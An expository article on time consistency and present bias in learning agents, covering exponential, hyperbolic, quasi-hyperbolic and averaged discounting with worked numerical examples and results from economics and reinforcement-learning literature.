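# Time consistency and present bias in learning agents with several or state-dependent discount factors

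## What are discounting, time consistency and present bias?

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. People discount when they take a smaller sum now over a larger one next year, and engineers build discounting into artificial agents that learn by trial and error so that reaching a goal sooner is worth more. An agent is time-consistent if, without new information, the plan it judges best today is still the one it judges best when the later steps come due. Present bias is a form of discounting in which a delay reduces a reward's weight more if it starts now than if the same delay starts later. These ideas belong to the study of intertemporal choice, which *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) defines as decisions that trade off costs and benefits at different times.

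Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, describe a constant discount factor as the norm in machine learning, while social scientists often let it vary between people or with circumstances. An agent with several discount factors, or one that depends on its situation, loses some guarantees that a single constant factor provides.

### Rewards, states and values

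In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts in steps. At each step it is in a *state*, meaning everything about its situation that matters for what happens next. It takes an action, receives a numerical *reward*, and moves to a new state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The *value function* V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onward under its policy, with each reward weighted according to its delay.

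A *discount function* D(t) gives the weight that the agent now puts on a reward t steps away, with D(0) = 1. The agent values a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … at r₀ + D(1)r₁ + D(2)r₂ + …. In the standard case, D(t) = γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1, so each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ.

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, list the usual reasons for discounting an artificial agent's rewards. The total reward over an endless future can be infinite if it isn't discounted. With a discount factor γ, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 2 for γ = 0.5. Discounting also favours short paths to a goal, which saves time and energy. Finally, it can represent the chance that the task ends. An agent that survives each step with probability γ,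 and gets nothing afterwards, should discount its rewards by a factor of γ per step.

Most algorithms in the field rest on the Bellman equation,

V(s) = r + γV(s′),

where r is the reward at this step and s′ is the next state. (Where chance decides the next state, V(s′) becomes an average over the possibilities.) The equation follows from pulling γ out of the sum: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … is the same as r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …), and the bracket is the value of the next state. An algorithm can therefore learn about the distant future by comparing neighbouring states, without waiting for all the rewards to come in.

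This only works because each extra step of delay multiplies a reward by the same number. The ratio D(t+1)/D(t) is the *one-step factor*, the number by which a reward's value is multiplied when its delay grows from t to t+1 steps. For γ^t, it equals γ at every distance. Suppose instead that D(t) = 1/(1+t), and that the only reward is 12, two steps ahead. It is worth 12/3 = 4 now and 12/2 = 6 from the next state, where it is one step away, so the equation must multiply 6 by 2/3 to get 4. If the reward is one step further off, the two values are 3 and 4, and the multiplier must be 3/4. No single number can therefore replace γ, and the value of the next state is no longer enough to compute the value of this one. Schultheis and colleagues, who work in continuous time, note that the exponential is the only "memory-less" discount function, and that once they replace it, the value function depends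 on elapsed time as well as on the state.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting

Three discount functions recur in the literature. *Exponential* discounting, D(t) = γ^t, is the form used in the Bellman equation. *Hyperbolic* discounting, D(t) = 1/(1+kt), falls steeply at first and more slowly later. Schultheis and colleagues note that it often describes human choices better than exponential discounting does. *Quasi-hyperbolic* discounting multiplies all later rewards by an extra factor β < 1, so D(0) = 1 and D(t) = βδ^t for t ≥ 1. Benthall and Lujan credit the economist David Laibson with introducing it as a tractable approximation to hyperbolic discounting, though Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had written down the same form in 1968.

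The one-step factors show the difference at a glance.

| Discount function | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 10/11 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.95 | 0.665 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Under the hyperbola, a one-step wait that starts now halves a reward's value, while the same wait starting nine steps from now reduces it by only an eleventh. The quasi-hyperbolic agent applies all of its extra discount to the first step and discounts exponentially after that. Both are present-biased. The hyperbola also gives infinite value to a steady reward that never ends, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Preventing such infinite values is one of the purposes of discounting.

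### One hundred dollars or one hundred and ten

Many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but thirty days later would rather have 100 dollars today than 110 tomorrow. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) opens with this example. A *preference reversal* is a switch like this one, which happens only because the payment dates are closer, while the dates and sums themselves stay the same.

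An agent waits for the larger sum whenever the one-step discount factor exceeds 100/110, or 10/11. An exponential agent uses the same factor γ at every step, so its choice does not depend on how far away the sums are. With γ = 0.9, it values the 110 dollars at 99 when the 100 are available immediately, so it takes the 100, and it would have chosen the same a month earlier. With γ = 0.95, it always waits.

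The hyperbolic agent with k = 1 per day changes its preference over time. On day 0 the 100 dollars are worth 100/31, about 3.23, and the 110 are worth 110/32, about 3.44, so the agent plans to wait. On day 21 the smaller payment is nine days away, the one-step discount factor is 10/11, and both options are worth 10. From day 22 the agent prefers the 100 dollars, and by day 30 they are worth 100 while the 110 are worth 55.

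Those day-0 values are implausibly low for a person, and a gentler curve only partly fixes this. The simple hyperbola produces this reversal only if k is above 0.1 per day, which means valuing 100 dollars a month away at less than 25 dollars now. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.999, the quasi-hyperbolic form gives the same reversal while valuing the distant 100 dollars at about 68 dollars. It also places the switch on the last day, so the two forms predict different timing, and there is little evidence on when people actually switch. A registered report, *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone*, describes reversals as common in everyday life and in the laboratory, but notes that earlier tests had not supported the models' predictions of when they occur. Those tests had also ignored the effect of a reward's size on how steeply people discount it.

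### A bent curve is not yet a change of plan

Present bias and time inconsistency are different, though the dollar example contains both. Present bias is a property of the discount curve at one moment, so two questions asked on the same afternoon can detect it: would you prefer 100 dollars today or 110 tomorrow, and would you prefer 100 dollars in 30 days or 110 in 31? Schultheis and colleagues describe a similar pair, with the later choice a year away. A person who takes the 100 in the near case and the 110 in the far one is present-biased, but has not changed any plan. Time inconsistency is a change of plan between one moment and a later one.

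They are linked by an assumption about how the curve moves. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gave the example of the pleasure of drinking champagne next September 26. The date may matter to him because of how far away it is, in which case its weight will change as it approaches, or because it is his birthday, in which case its weight will stay the same. The first case is *sliding discounting*, which weights a reward by its distance from the present and restarts the curve at every step. The second is *calendar discounting*, which gives each date a fixed weight at the start.

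Suppose an agent uses the hyperbola with k = 1 to fix the weight of each calendar date on day 0. Day 30 has weight 1/31 and day 31 has weight 1/32, and they keep those weights when day 30 arrives. The agent therefore waits for its 110 dollars, as planned, even though its curve on day 0 was present-biased. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is time-consistent with any set of weights, as long as the ratios between the weights of different dates never change. However, two agents with identical curves, switched on a month apart, may make opposite choices about the same two payments.

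An agent can be time-inconsistent without present bias. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that gives full weight to this step and the next and ignores everything later. It doesn't discount a one-step delay starting now, which is the opposite of present bias. Suppose a prize grows while the agent waits, and is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At every step the next prize is larger and counts just as much, so the agent always plans to collect at the next step and never collects anything. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 takes the 3/4 at the third step, and one with γ = 0.5 takes the 1/2 immediately.

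Exponential discounting is time consistent because moving the present forward multiplies every weight by the same number, so sliding and calendar weights rank plans the same way. Strotz showed that no other sliding discount function has this property.

### Samuelson, Strotz and three kinds of agent

Paul Samuelson introduced the exponential form to economics in 1937, in "A Note on Measurement of Utility". *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) argues that Samuelson wanted to measure utility and needed choices over time only as a means to that end. Samuelson assumed a constant discount rate "for simplicity", and called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise a discounted sum of this sort. He noticed that his results would be the same if the individual always discounted from the current moment instead of from the start of the period. This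 property is time consistency, which he thought a minor point.

Strotz's main question was whether a person who picks the best plan for spending a fixed stock of wealth over several years will keep to it if he is free to reconsider later and everything turns out as expected. Strotz answered that in general he will not. His evidence came mostly from ordinary life, such as resolutions that always begin next month, savings clubs that people join despite poor interest, and the furlough that the United States Army offered recruits from the day they enlisted. He also had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, giving up the interest. These observations fit a present-biased discount curve that slides forward with the current date, but he did not claim to have measured one.

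Strotz described several ways in which a person with such a curve might behave, and Lattimore and Hutter later defined the corresponding policies for artificial agents. The dollar example is enough to tell them apart:

- A *naive agent* re-plans at every step and expects to follow each new plan, so it intends to wait for the 110 dollars and then takes the 100 on day 30.
- A *sophisticated agent* foresees its own re-planning and chooses the best action given it, so on day 0 it already counts on 100 dollars and makes no arrangements that depend on 110.
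- A *committed agent* carries out the plan that was best at the start, and collects the 110 dollars on day 31.

An agent usually needs outside help to commit itself, and one that foresees its later choices has a reason to pay for that help. If someone offered on day 0 to lock in the later payment, a sophisticated agent with the k = 1 hyperbola would give up as much as 6.77 dollars of the 110, while a naive agent would see no reason to pay. Strotz thought that people bind themselves less often than the theory suggests because the future is uncertain, which gives keeping an option open some value.

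### An agent with two discount factors

A learning agent can hold two discount factors, such as 0.5 and 0.9, and weight them equally. Its discount function is then the average of the two exponential ones, D(t) = ½·0.5^t + ½·0.9^t, an instance of *averaged discounting*. Either factor alone would make the agent time-consistent. With both, how much weight does the agent put on a delayed reward, and does each extra step of delay reduce that weight by the same proportion? If not, will the agent carry out its plans, or end up like the person on day 30? Another question is whether the agent turns to near-term payoffs as a deadline approaches. This can happen without any inconsistency, because even an agent with a stable plan has no reason to invest in rewards that would arrive after the deadline.

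## How does averaging discount factors change the weight of delayed rewards?

An agent that gives equal weight to the discount factors 0.5 and 0.9 values a reward one step away at 0.7 of its full worth, as an agent with the single factor 0.7 would. At two steps, the single factor gives a weight of 0.7² = 0.49, while the average of 0.5² and 0.9² is 0.53. By ten steps, the averaged weight is about six times the single-factor weight.

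The difference arises because the 0.5 component quickly shrinks to almost nothing. At ten steps, 0.5^10 is about 0.001 and 0.9^10 is about 0.35, so nearly all of the remaining weight comes from the 0.9 component. One more step of delay then multiplies the weight by about 0.9, as it would for an agent with that discount factor alone.

### Why the one-step factor rises

Take any set of distinct discount factors γᵢ with positive weights wᵢ that sum to 1, so that D(t) = Σ wᵢγᵢ^t. Write g(t) for the one-step factor:

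g(t) = D(t+1)/D(t) = Σ wᵢγᵢ^(t+1) / Σ wᵢγᵢ^t.

Each term in the numerator is the matching term in the denominator multiplied by γᵢ. The one-step factor is therefore a weighted average of the γᵢ,

g(t) = Σ pᵢ(t)γᵢ, with pᵢ(t) = wᵢγᵢ^t / D(t).

The share pᵢ(t) is the fraction of D(t) that component i supplies. The shares start at wᵢ and always sum to 1. One more step of delay multiplies component i's contribution by γᵢ and the total by g(t), so pᵢ(t+1) = pᵢ(t)γᵢ/g(t). A component whose factor is above the current average gains share, and one below it loses share. Averaging the factors with the new shares gives

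g(t+1) = Σ pᵢ(t)γᵢ² / g(t),

and subtracting g(t) from both sides gives

g(t+1) − g(t) = [Σ pᵢ(t)γᵢ² − g(t)²] / g(t) = Var_t(γ) / g(t),

where Var_t(γ) is the variance of the factors under the shares at distance t. A variance is zero only when a single factor holds the whole share, and otherwise it is positive. With two or more positive factors, then, the one-step factor rises at every step. It starts at the weighted mean of the factors and approaches the largest of them.

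In the running example, the two factors, 0.5 and 0.9, each lie 0.2 from their mean of 0.7, so the variance at the start is 0.04. Dividing this variance by the mean gives about 0.057, which raises the one-step factor from 0.7 to 0.757.

| Distance t | D(t) | One-step factor | Share of the 0.9 component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.700 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.757 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.806 | 76% |
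| 3 | 0.427 | 0.841 | 85% |
| 4 | 0.359 | 0.865 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.175 | 0.899 | 99.7% |

Averaging makes the agent present-biased. Suppose it can have a reward of 10 at some date or 12.5 one step later. Waiting is better if the discount factor for that extra step is above 0.8. The agent takes the 10 if it is available now, but prefers the 12.5 if both rewards are two steps further away. An agent with a single factor of 0.5 would take the 10 in both cases, and one with 0.9 would wait in both.

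The larger factor eventually dominates with any positive starting weight, though a smaller weight delays this. If 0.9 had a weight of only 1 percent, the one-step factor would begin at 0.504. The 0.9 component's share would grow by a factor of 1.8 per step relative to the other's, and would pass one half at the eighth step. The starting weights also permanently affect the level of the curve. At long delays, the equal-weight agent's D(t) is close to ½·0.9^t, so it values distant rewards at about half of what the 0.9 agent would, even though their one-step factors are nearly equal.

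Values average in the same way as weights. The endless reward of 1 per step, worth 2 with the factor 0.5 and 10 with 0.9, is therefore worth 6 to the averaged agent. A single factor of 5/6 would also give 6, but it would give more weight than the averaged agent does to rewards one to eight steps away, and less from the ninth step on. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) prove in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that, in general, a policy's value under an averaged discount function is the same average of its values under the component factors. The result requires the same policy in every component. The best policy for 0.5 may differ from the best policy for 0.9, and there may be no policy that achieves the average of their two best values.

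### The far future

Economists usually work in continuous time, where the counterpart of the one-step factor is the discount rate r(t) = −D′(t)/D(t), the proportional speed at which the discount function D(t) falls. Exponential discounting has a constant rate r, with γ = e^(−r), so a high rate means a low discount factor. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2016) shows that the rate of an average of exponentials is the mean of the component rates, weighted by the same shares as above. The paper's calculation also shows that this mean declines at a speed equal to the variance of the component rates under those shares.

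The economist Martin Weitzman had already shown that someone who is unsure which constant discount rate is right, and who averages the discount functions by weighting each by its probability, should discount the far-distant future at the lowest possible rate. If rates of 1, 2 and 3 percent a year are equally likely, the rate implied by the average starts at 2 percent and falls to about 1.4 percent after a century and about 1.15 percent after two.

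Anchugina and colleagues call a discount rate that falls with distance *decreasing impatience*, and prove that in their setting it is equivalent to present bias. Averaging can produce it even when the components are not exponential. Their measure of how strongly a curve bends is −r′/r, the proportional speed at which the discount rate r falls. This index is 0 for an exponential curve and h/(1+ht) for the hyperbola 1/(1+ht). At every distance, the index of an average is at least as high as the lowest index among its components, and strictly higher wherever the components' rates differ. Averaging exponentials with different rates therefore produces decreasing impatience, because each has an index of 0. The average need not bend more than its most bent component, and in one of their examples, the average of two curves isn't consistently more bent than either one.

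Averaging discount functions can produce a falling discount rate even when each function's own rate rises. Anchugina and colleagues take this result from reliability theory, where a machine's failure rate corresponds to the discount rate. When batches of parts with rising failure rates are mixed, the failure rate of the mixture can eventually fall because the weak parts fail first.

Weitzman's limit does not distinguish between hyperbolas, because every hyperbola's discount rate falls to zero. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2017) therefore describes an average of hyperbolas by h(t), the parameter of the single hyperbola that would give the same weight at delay t. With equal parts of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, h(t) falls from 0.02 towards the harmonic mean, 0.0164, and so stays well above the lowest value. At long delays 1/(1+ht) is close to 1/(ht),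 so all the components shrink at nearly the same rate. Their shares of the total weight settle at about 55, 27 and 18 percent, whereas in an average of exponentials the most patient component's share approaches 100 percent.

### Which discount functions are averages of exponentials?

Hyperbolic discounting is one. Give equal weight to every discount factor between 0 and 1, and the weight of a reward t steps away is the average of γ^t over that interval, which is 1/(1+t). Fedus and colleagues write the general form as

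∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1+kt),

which follows because the integral of γ^(kt) is γ^(kt+1)/(kt+1), and this equals 1/(kt+1) at γ = 1 and 0 at γ = 0. When k is not 1, the per-step factors in the average are γ^k. If γ stands for the per-step factor itself, the weights have the density (1/k)γ^(1/k−1). For k = 0.1 that is 10γ⁹, which puts most of the weight near 1.

The one-step factor of the k = 1 hyperbola is (t+1)/(t+2), which approaches 1 as t grows because the average includes factors arbitrarily close to 1. When the average uses a finite set of factors below 1, its one-step factor never exceeds the largest of them, so it can follow the hyperbola only over a limited range of delays. This limit also applies to deep-learning agents that approximate the integral with a handful of factors.

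Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is an average of only two components, with weight 1−β on the factor 0 and weight β on the factor δ. With the convention that 0^0 = 1, the first component values an immediate reward fully and a delayed one not at all, so the average is 1 at t = 0 and βδ^t from then on. For β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, as in the earlier table of discount functions, the component that values only immediate reward has weight 0.3 and the ordinary exponential discounter has weight 0.7. The variance formula also explains why the one-step factor rises once, from βδ to δ, and then stays constant. After one step the zero component has no share left, so the variance is zero.

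Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021), in *Decreasing impatience*, state that quasi-hyperbolic discounting cannot be an average of exponentials. They divide βδ^t = Σ aᵢδᵢ^t by δ^t, so the sum on the right must equal β at every delay. This forces every δᵢ to equal δ if all the factors are positive, as their definitions require. The argument does not apply to a component with the factor 0, because it drops out of the sum at any positive delay.

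Some other discount functions are not averages of exponentials under any convention. In an average with positive weights, the one-step factor never falls, but with a fixed look-ahead window, like that of the agent that counted only this step and the next, it falls from 1 to 0.

Some present-biased curves also cannot be produced by averaging positive discount factors. Chambers and colleagues define a generalised form of quasi-hyperbolic discounting that applies the extra penalty β to each of the first several steps. If it applies to the first two, then with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 the one-step factors are 0.665, 0.665, 0.95, 0.95 and so on. In an average, two equal one-step factors in a row mean that the discount factors being averaged have zero variance. There is then only one discount factor, so the one-step factor cannot later rise to 0.95. A rising one-step factor is therefore necessary for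 a curve to be an average of several positive factors, but it is not sufficient. Felix Hausdorff 's exact condition, found in 1921, is that D(t) must fall, the drops must shrink, the amount by which they shrink must also shrink, and so on indefinitely.

Negative weights would allow more shapes of discount curve, and the result on averaged values in Fedus and colleagues does not require positive weights. For example, the curve 1.1·0.9^t − 0.1·0.5^t has one-step factors that start at 0.94, 0.921 and 0.912 and fall towards 0.9. An agent with this curve becomes less willing to wait as the options move further away, which is the opposite of present bias. Averaged discounting as defined here excludes this curve, whose weights can't be probabilities because one is negative.

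Chambers and colleagues also prove that, if the one-step factor stays bounded away from 1, the whole class of curves whose one-step factor never falls can be described in other ways. Each such curve is proportional to a geometric mean of their generalised quasi-hyperbolic curves. Each component has at most one jump in its one-step factor, and multiplying components that jump at different delays can produce any rising sequence. Each such curve could also be the list of prices in a market where exponential discounters with fixed budgets buy payoffs due at different dates. The price for each date is the highest of the buyers' suitably scaled valuations. If two buyers have factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the less patient one might buy the payoffs due at the first few dates and the more patient one the rest, so the one-step factor would start at 0.5 and end at 0.9.

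A single question can test the whole class. Suppose an investment grows at a fixed rate of interest, and the agent can have all of it mature at one date, or half a step earlier and half a step later. An agent whose one-step factor never falls will always accept the split, so one refusal is enough to show that an agent is outside the class. If 100 is invested at 30 percent per step, the running example's agent values the whole sum in one step at 130 × 0.7 = 91. It values the split at 50 now plus 84.5 × 0.53 in two steps, about 94.8 in total, so it accepts. An agent whose look-ahead window ends after one step refuses the split, because it gives no weight to the second half.

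### Uncertainty about a constant risk

An agent that does not know how dangerous its environment is has a good reason to average discount functions. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considers a reward that the recipient may never collect. The *hazard rate* is the risk of losing the reward per unit of time. If the hazard rate is a known constant λ, the reward survives to time t with probability e^(−λt), so discounting by the chance of survival is exponential, with γ = e^(−λ).

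Now suppose that the hazard rate is constant but unknown. The agent has to weight each possible survival curve by the probability density p(λ) that it assigns to that hazard rate:

D(t) = ∫₀^∞ p(λ)e^(−λt) dλ.

Sozou takes an exponential density, p(λ) = (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which has mean k and makes low hazards more likely than high ones. Substituting it gives

D(t) = (1/k)∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt),

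which is the hyperbola. A review, *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, gives the example of a lender who should charge interest in line with the risk of default. If the lender doesn't know which risk a borrower presents, the repayments due furthest in the future are worth something mainly in the case where the borrower is reliable.

Likewise, in the running example, an agent that thinks its chance of surviving each step is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9 should average the two curves equally. The shares pᵢ(t) are then the probabilities it would assign to the two cases after surviving t steps, which matters once the agent can revise its beliefs.

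The discount function depends on the belief about the hazard rate. Fedus and colleagues list the functions for a known hazard rate, an exponential density and a uniform density. The weights below assume an average hazard rate of 0.1 per step in all three cases.

| Belief about the hazard rate | Discount function | t = 1 | t = 10 | t = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.1 | e^(−0.1t) | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.007 |
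| Uniform between 0 and 0.2 | (1 − e^(−0.2t))/(0.2t) | 0.906 | 0.432 | 0.100 |
| Exponential with mean 0.1 | 1/(1+0.1t) | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.167 |

The three beliefs give almost the same weight to a reward one step away, but the weights they give to a reward fifty steps away differ by a factor of more than 20. The weight at long delays depends on how much probability the agent assigns to hazard rates close to zero, and that probability is hard to learn from short experience.

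Sozou's argument shows that a hyperbolic curve can be a sensible response to risk, but not that people or animals who discount hyperbolically hold such beliefs. Fedus and colleagues note another explanation, from Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, in which the same behaviour comes from uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. The curve alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Averaging the factors or averaging the curves

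The hazard interpretation holds only if the hazard is drawn once and then stays fixed. If the survival probability were redrawn at every step, as 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability, the agent would survive each step with probability 0.7, regardless of earlier draws, and should discount by 0.7^t. This is the same as averaging the discount factors first and then raising the average to the power t.

Another agent might average the two hazard rates and treat the mean as the known rate. The hazard rates are about 0.693 for the discount factor 0.5 and 0.105 for 0.9, so their mean is about 0.399. This agent discounts by e^(−0.399t), or about 0.671^t, which is the geometric mean of the two exponential curves, √(0.5^t × 0.9^t).

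| What the agent averages | D(1) | D(2) | D(4) | D(10) | One-step factor at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factors: 0.7^t | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.240 | 0.028 | 0.7 |
| Hazard rates, or curves geometrically: 0.671^t | 0.671 | 0.45 | 0.203 | 0.018 | 0.671 |
| Curves arithmetically | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.359 | 0.175 | 0.899 |

Only the arithmetic average of the discount curves is present-biased. Averaging the discount factors 0.5 and 0.9 instead gives a single factor of 0.7, and an agent that uses it discounts exponentially.

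The right average also depends on its purpose. Chambers and colleagues ask how a group should combine its members' discount functions when it compares single rewards at different dates, and they set three conditions. First, if all members prefer one dated reward to another, the group must too. Second, the group's comparison of two dates may depend only on how its members compare those dates. Third, if the group recombines its members' curves at a later date, the result must be its original curve moved forward to that date. They prove that only a geometric mean meets all three conditions. The arithmetic average fails the third. For the curves 0.5^t and 0.9^t, recombining after one step again gives a one-step factor of 0.7, but the original average gave 0.757 for that step.

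However, when rewards come in sequences, the geometric mean can reject an option that every component prefers. Suppose an agent chooses between 135 in one step, and 45 now plus 100 in two steps. With the factor 0.5, the pair is worth 70 and the single payment 67.5. With 0.9, the pair is worth 126 and the single payment 121.5. Both components prefer the pair, and so does the arithmetic average of the curves, at 98 to 94.5. But the agent with 0.671^t narrowly prefers the single payment, at 90.6 to 90, as does the agent with 0.7^t, at 94.5 to 94. The arithmetic average of the curves cannot go against a unanimous preference, because its value for any sequence is the average of the components' values. Chambers and colleagues acknowledge the restriction, and note that requiring the group to respect unanimity over sequences would lead back to adding up the members' valuations.

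### One stream of rewards or several

So far, every component has valued the same reward stream r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and the agent values that stream at Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ γᵢ^t rₜ. Changing the order of the sums gives Σₜ D(t)rₜ, so one discount function describes all of the agent's choices, whatever the rewards are. Likewise, Anchugina and colleagues can write down a collective discount function for a group because they assume that all members get the same utility from any given outcome and differ only in how they discount it.

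The case is different when each discount factor applies to its own reward stream. Fedus and colleagues distinguish their agent, which values one stream over several horizons, from earlier designs that split the reward into parts and gave each part its own factor. One such design used different factors for the game's rewards and for an exploration bonus. In these earlier designs, the agent's total value is Σᵢ Σₜ γᵢ^t rₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, where rₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the reward in stream i at time t.

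In general, no single discount function D(t) can reproduce the choices of an agent that discounts different kinds of reward at different rates. Suppose a robot discounts rewards for saving energy by a factor of 0.5 per step and rewards for finishing jobs by a factor of 0.9. It can have 3 units of the energy reward or 1 unit of the job reward, both on the same date. It prefers the energy reward if the date is now (3 to 1) or one step away (1.5 to 0.9). If the date is two steps away, it prefers the job reward, which is then worth 0.81 while the energy reward is worth 0.75. A single discount function would multiply both rewards by the same number, so the robot's preference could not depend on the date.

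The fraction of value lost to delay also depends on the mix of rewards. If the robot postpones 1 unit of each reward from now to the next step, their combined value falls from 2 to 1.4, a one-step factor of 0.7. The factor is 0.6 for 3 units of energy reward and 1 of job reward, and 0.8 for 1 unit of energy reward and 3 of job reward.

Groups whose members consume separately have the same difficulty. *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2005) studies a group that divides its income efficiently among members with different constant discount rates. Impatient members consume more early, while patient members consume more later. The group's discount rate at each date is a weighted mean of its members' rates, with more weight on members who better tolerate fluctuations in their own consumption.

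This collective rate declines if people become more tolerant of fluctuations as they consume more, as economists usually assume, because the patient members then gain weight over time. It stays constant if tolerance does not change with consumption and rises if tolerance falls, so different discount rates alone do not make it decline. In one example with member rates of 20 and 5 percent, the collective rate stays near 20 percent for about nine years and then drops towards 5. In another, the members' rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 percent, the same kind of distribution that Sozou used for hazards. The collective rate starts at 7.5 percent, reaches 5 percent after 20 years and continues to fall, which gives a generalised hyperbola.

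The collective rate usually depends on the group's income as well as on the delay. Gollier and Zeckhauser calculate an example in which the patient member's tolerance also grows faster with consumption, which makes a richer group more patient at every horizon. The dependence on income is certain to disappear only if every member's tolerance rises with consumption at the same rate. The corresponding special case for a learning agent with several streams is that the rewards always arrive in fixed proportions, with stream i equal to wᵢ times a common reward. The agent then uses averaged discounting with the weights wᵢ.

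## Does an agent with averaged discounting keep to its plans?

An agent with averaged discounting does not always keep to its plans if it restarts its discount function at every step. For example, such an agent that averages the factors 0.5 and 0.9 will sometimes make a plan and later drop it, even though the rewards have not changed. The loss is often small, but some such agents put off a worthwhile job forever.

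### Consistent weights are rescaled copies

Let d_k(t) be the weight that an agent at step k puts on a reward due at step t. The agent has one list of weights at step 0 and may have a different list at each later step. Lattimore and Hutter call its discounting time-consistent if, in every possible environment, all these lists lead to the same best action in every situation. They prove that this is the case exactly when each later list is a rescaled copy of the first. For every step k there must be a positive number α_k such that

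d_k(t) = α_k d_0(t) for every t ≥ k.

Rescaling the weights is enough for the agent to keep to its plan. Multiplying all the weights by α_k multiplies the value of every remaining plan by α_k, so the same plan remains the best.

An agent is consistent only if its list at step k is a rescaled copy of its list at step 0. If it is not, the weights of some two future dates, s and t, have a different ratio at step k than at step 0. Suppose the agent can choose between a reward of size d_0(t) at date s and a reward of size d_0(s) at date t. At step 0 both are worth d_0(s) × d_0(t), so the agent is indifferent. At step k the ratio has changed, so one reward is worth more than the other. If the less valuable one is made very slightly larger, the agent plans at step 0 to take it but chooses the other at step k.

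Strotz's result follows from comparing the discount weights at steps 0 and 1. Under sliding discounting, the weight depends only on the delay, so d_k(t) = D(t−k). Time consistency requires the weights at step 1 to be proportional to those at step 0, so D(t−1) = α_1 D(t) for every t ≥ 1. The ratio D(t)/D(t−1) is therefore always 1/α_1. Since D(0) = 1, the discount function is D(t) = γ^t with γ = 1/α_1.

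Whenever two of the factors differ, averaged discounting fails this test because its one-step factor rises with distance. In the running example, the agent at step 0 gives weights of 0.7, 0.53 and 0.427 to rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3. When it restarts its discount function at step 1, the same rewards get weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.53. These are 1.43, 1.32 and 1.24 times the old weights, so no single α_1 relates the two sets.

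The theorem guarantees that such an agent will drop a plan in some environment. It does not say how common those environments are.

### A reward of 1 or a reward of 1.3

Suppose that the running example's agent can have a reward of 1 at step T or a reward of 1.3 at step T+1.

| When the agent compares them | Value of 1 at step T | Value of 1.3 at step T+1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps before T | 0.530 | 0.555 | Wait for 1.3 |
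| One step before T | 0.700 | 0.689 | Take 1 |
| At T | 1.000 | 0.910 | Take 1 |

The agent plans to wait, then changes its mind one step later and takes the smaller reward. An agent with only one of the two factors would never switch. At step T, waiting for 1.3 instead of taking 1 loses 0.35 under the factor 0.5 (1 − 1.3 × 0.5) and gains 0.17 under the factor 0.9 (1.3 × 0.9 − 1). Two steps before T, the agent multiplies the loss by 0.25 and the gain by 0.81, which gives 0.088 and 0.138. The gain is larger, so it plans to wait. One step before T, it multiplies them by 0.5 and 0.9, which gives 0.175 and 0.153. The loss is now larger, so it prefers the smaller reward.

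The agent reverses its choice at some point if the later reward is between about 1.11 and 1.43. It takes the 1 from every distance if the later reward is below that range, and always waits if it is above. Within the range, a larger reward makes the switch come later. The agent switches four steps before T when the reward is 1.15, and only at T when it is 1.4.

### What a change of plan can cost

Judged from two steps before T, the agent in this example loses only 0.025 of a possible 0.555, which is less than 5 percent.

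Lattimore and Hutter's agent is at the other extreme. It counts only this step and the next, and never collects a prize that keeps growing from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4. Its plan at the first step is worth 2/3, but it ends up with nothing. Lattimore and Hutter describe this as the worst behaviour that inconsistency can cause. They add that game-playing programs often discount in the same way, by searching a fixed number of moves ahead, but seldom seem to suffer for it. They attribute this to how few strategic games have a reward structure like the growing prize.

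The growing prize does not trap the agent in the running example. The agent values the 2/3 one step ahead at only 0.467, so it takes the 1/2 at once. However, it does get trapped by a job whose penalty comes before its reward. Suppose the agent can do a job once, at any step, and receives a reward of −1 when it does the job and 1.5 on the following step.

| When the agent does the job | Value now |
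|---|---|
| Now | 0.050 |
| In one step | 0.095 |
| In two steps | 0.111 |
| In three steps | 0.112 |
| In four steps | 0.107 |

The agent plans to do the job three steps from now. On the next step the table is the same, so the agent again plans to do the job three steps later, and it never does it. With a single factor of 0.9, it would do the job immediately, for a value of 0.35. With a single factor of 0.5, the job is worth −0.25, and the agent would never plan to do it.

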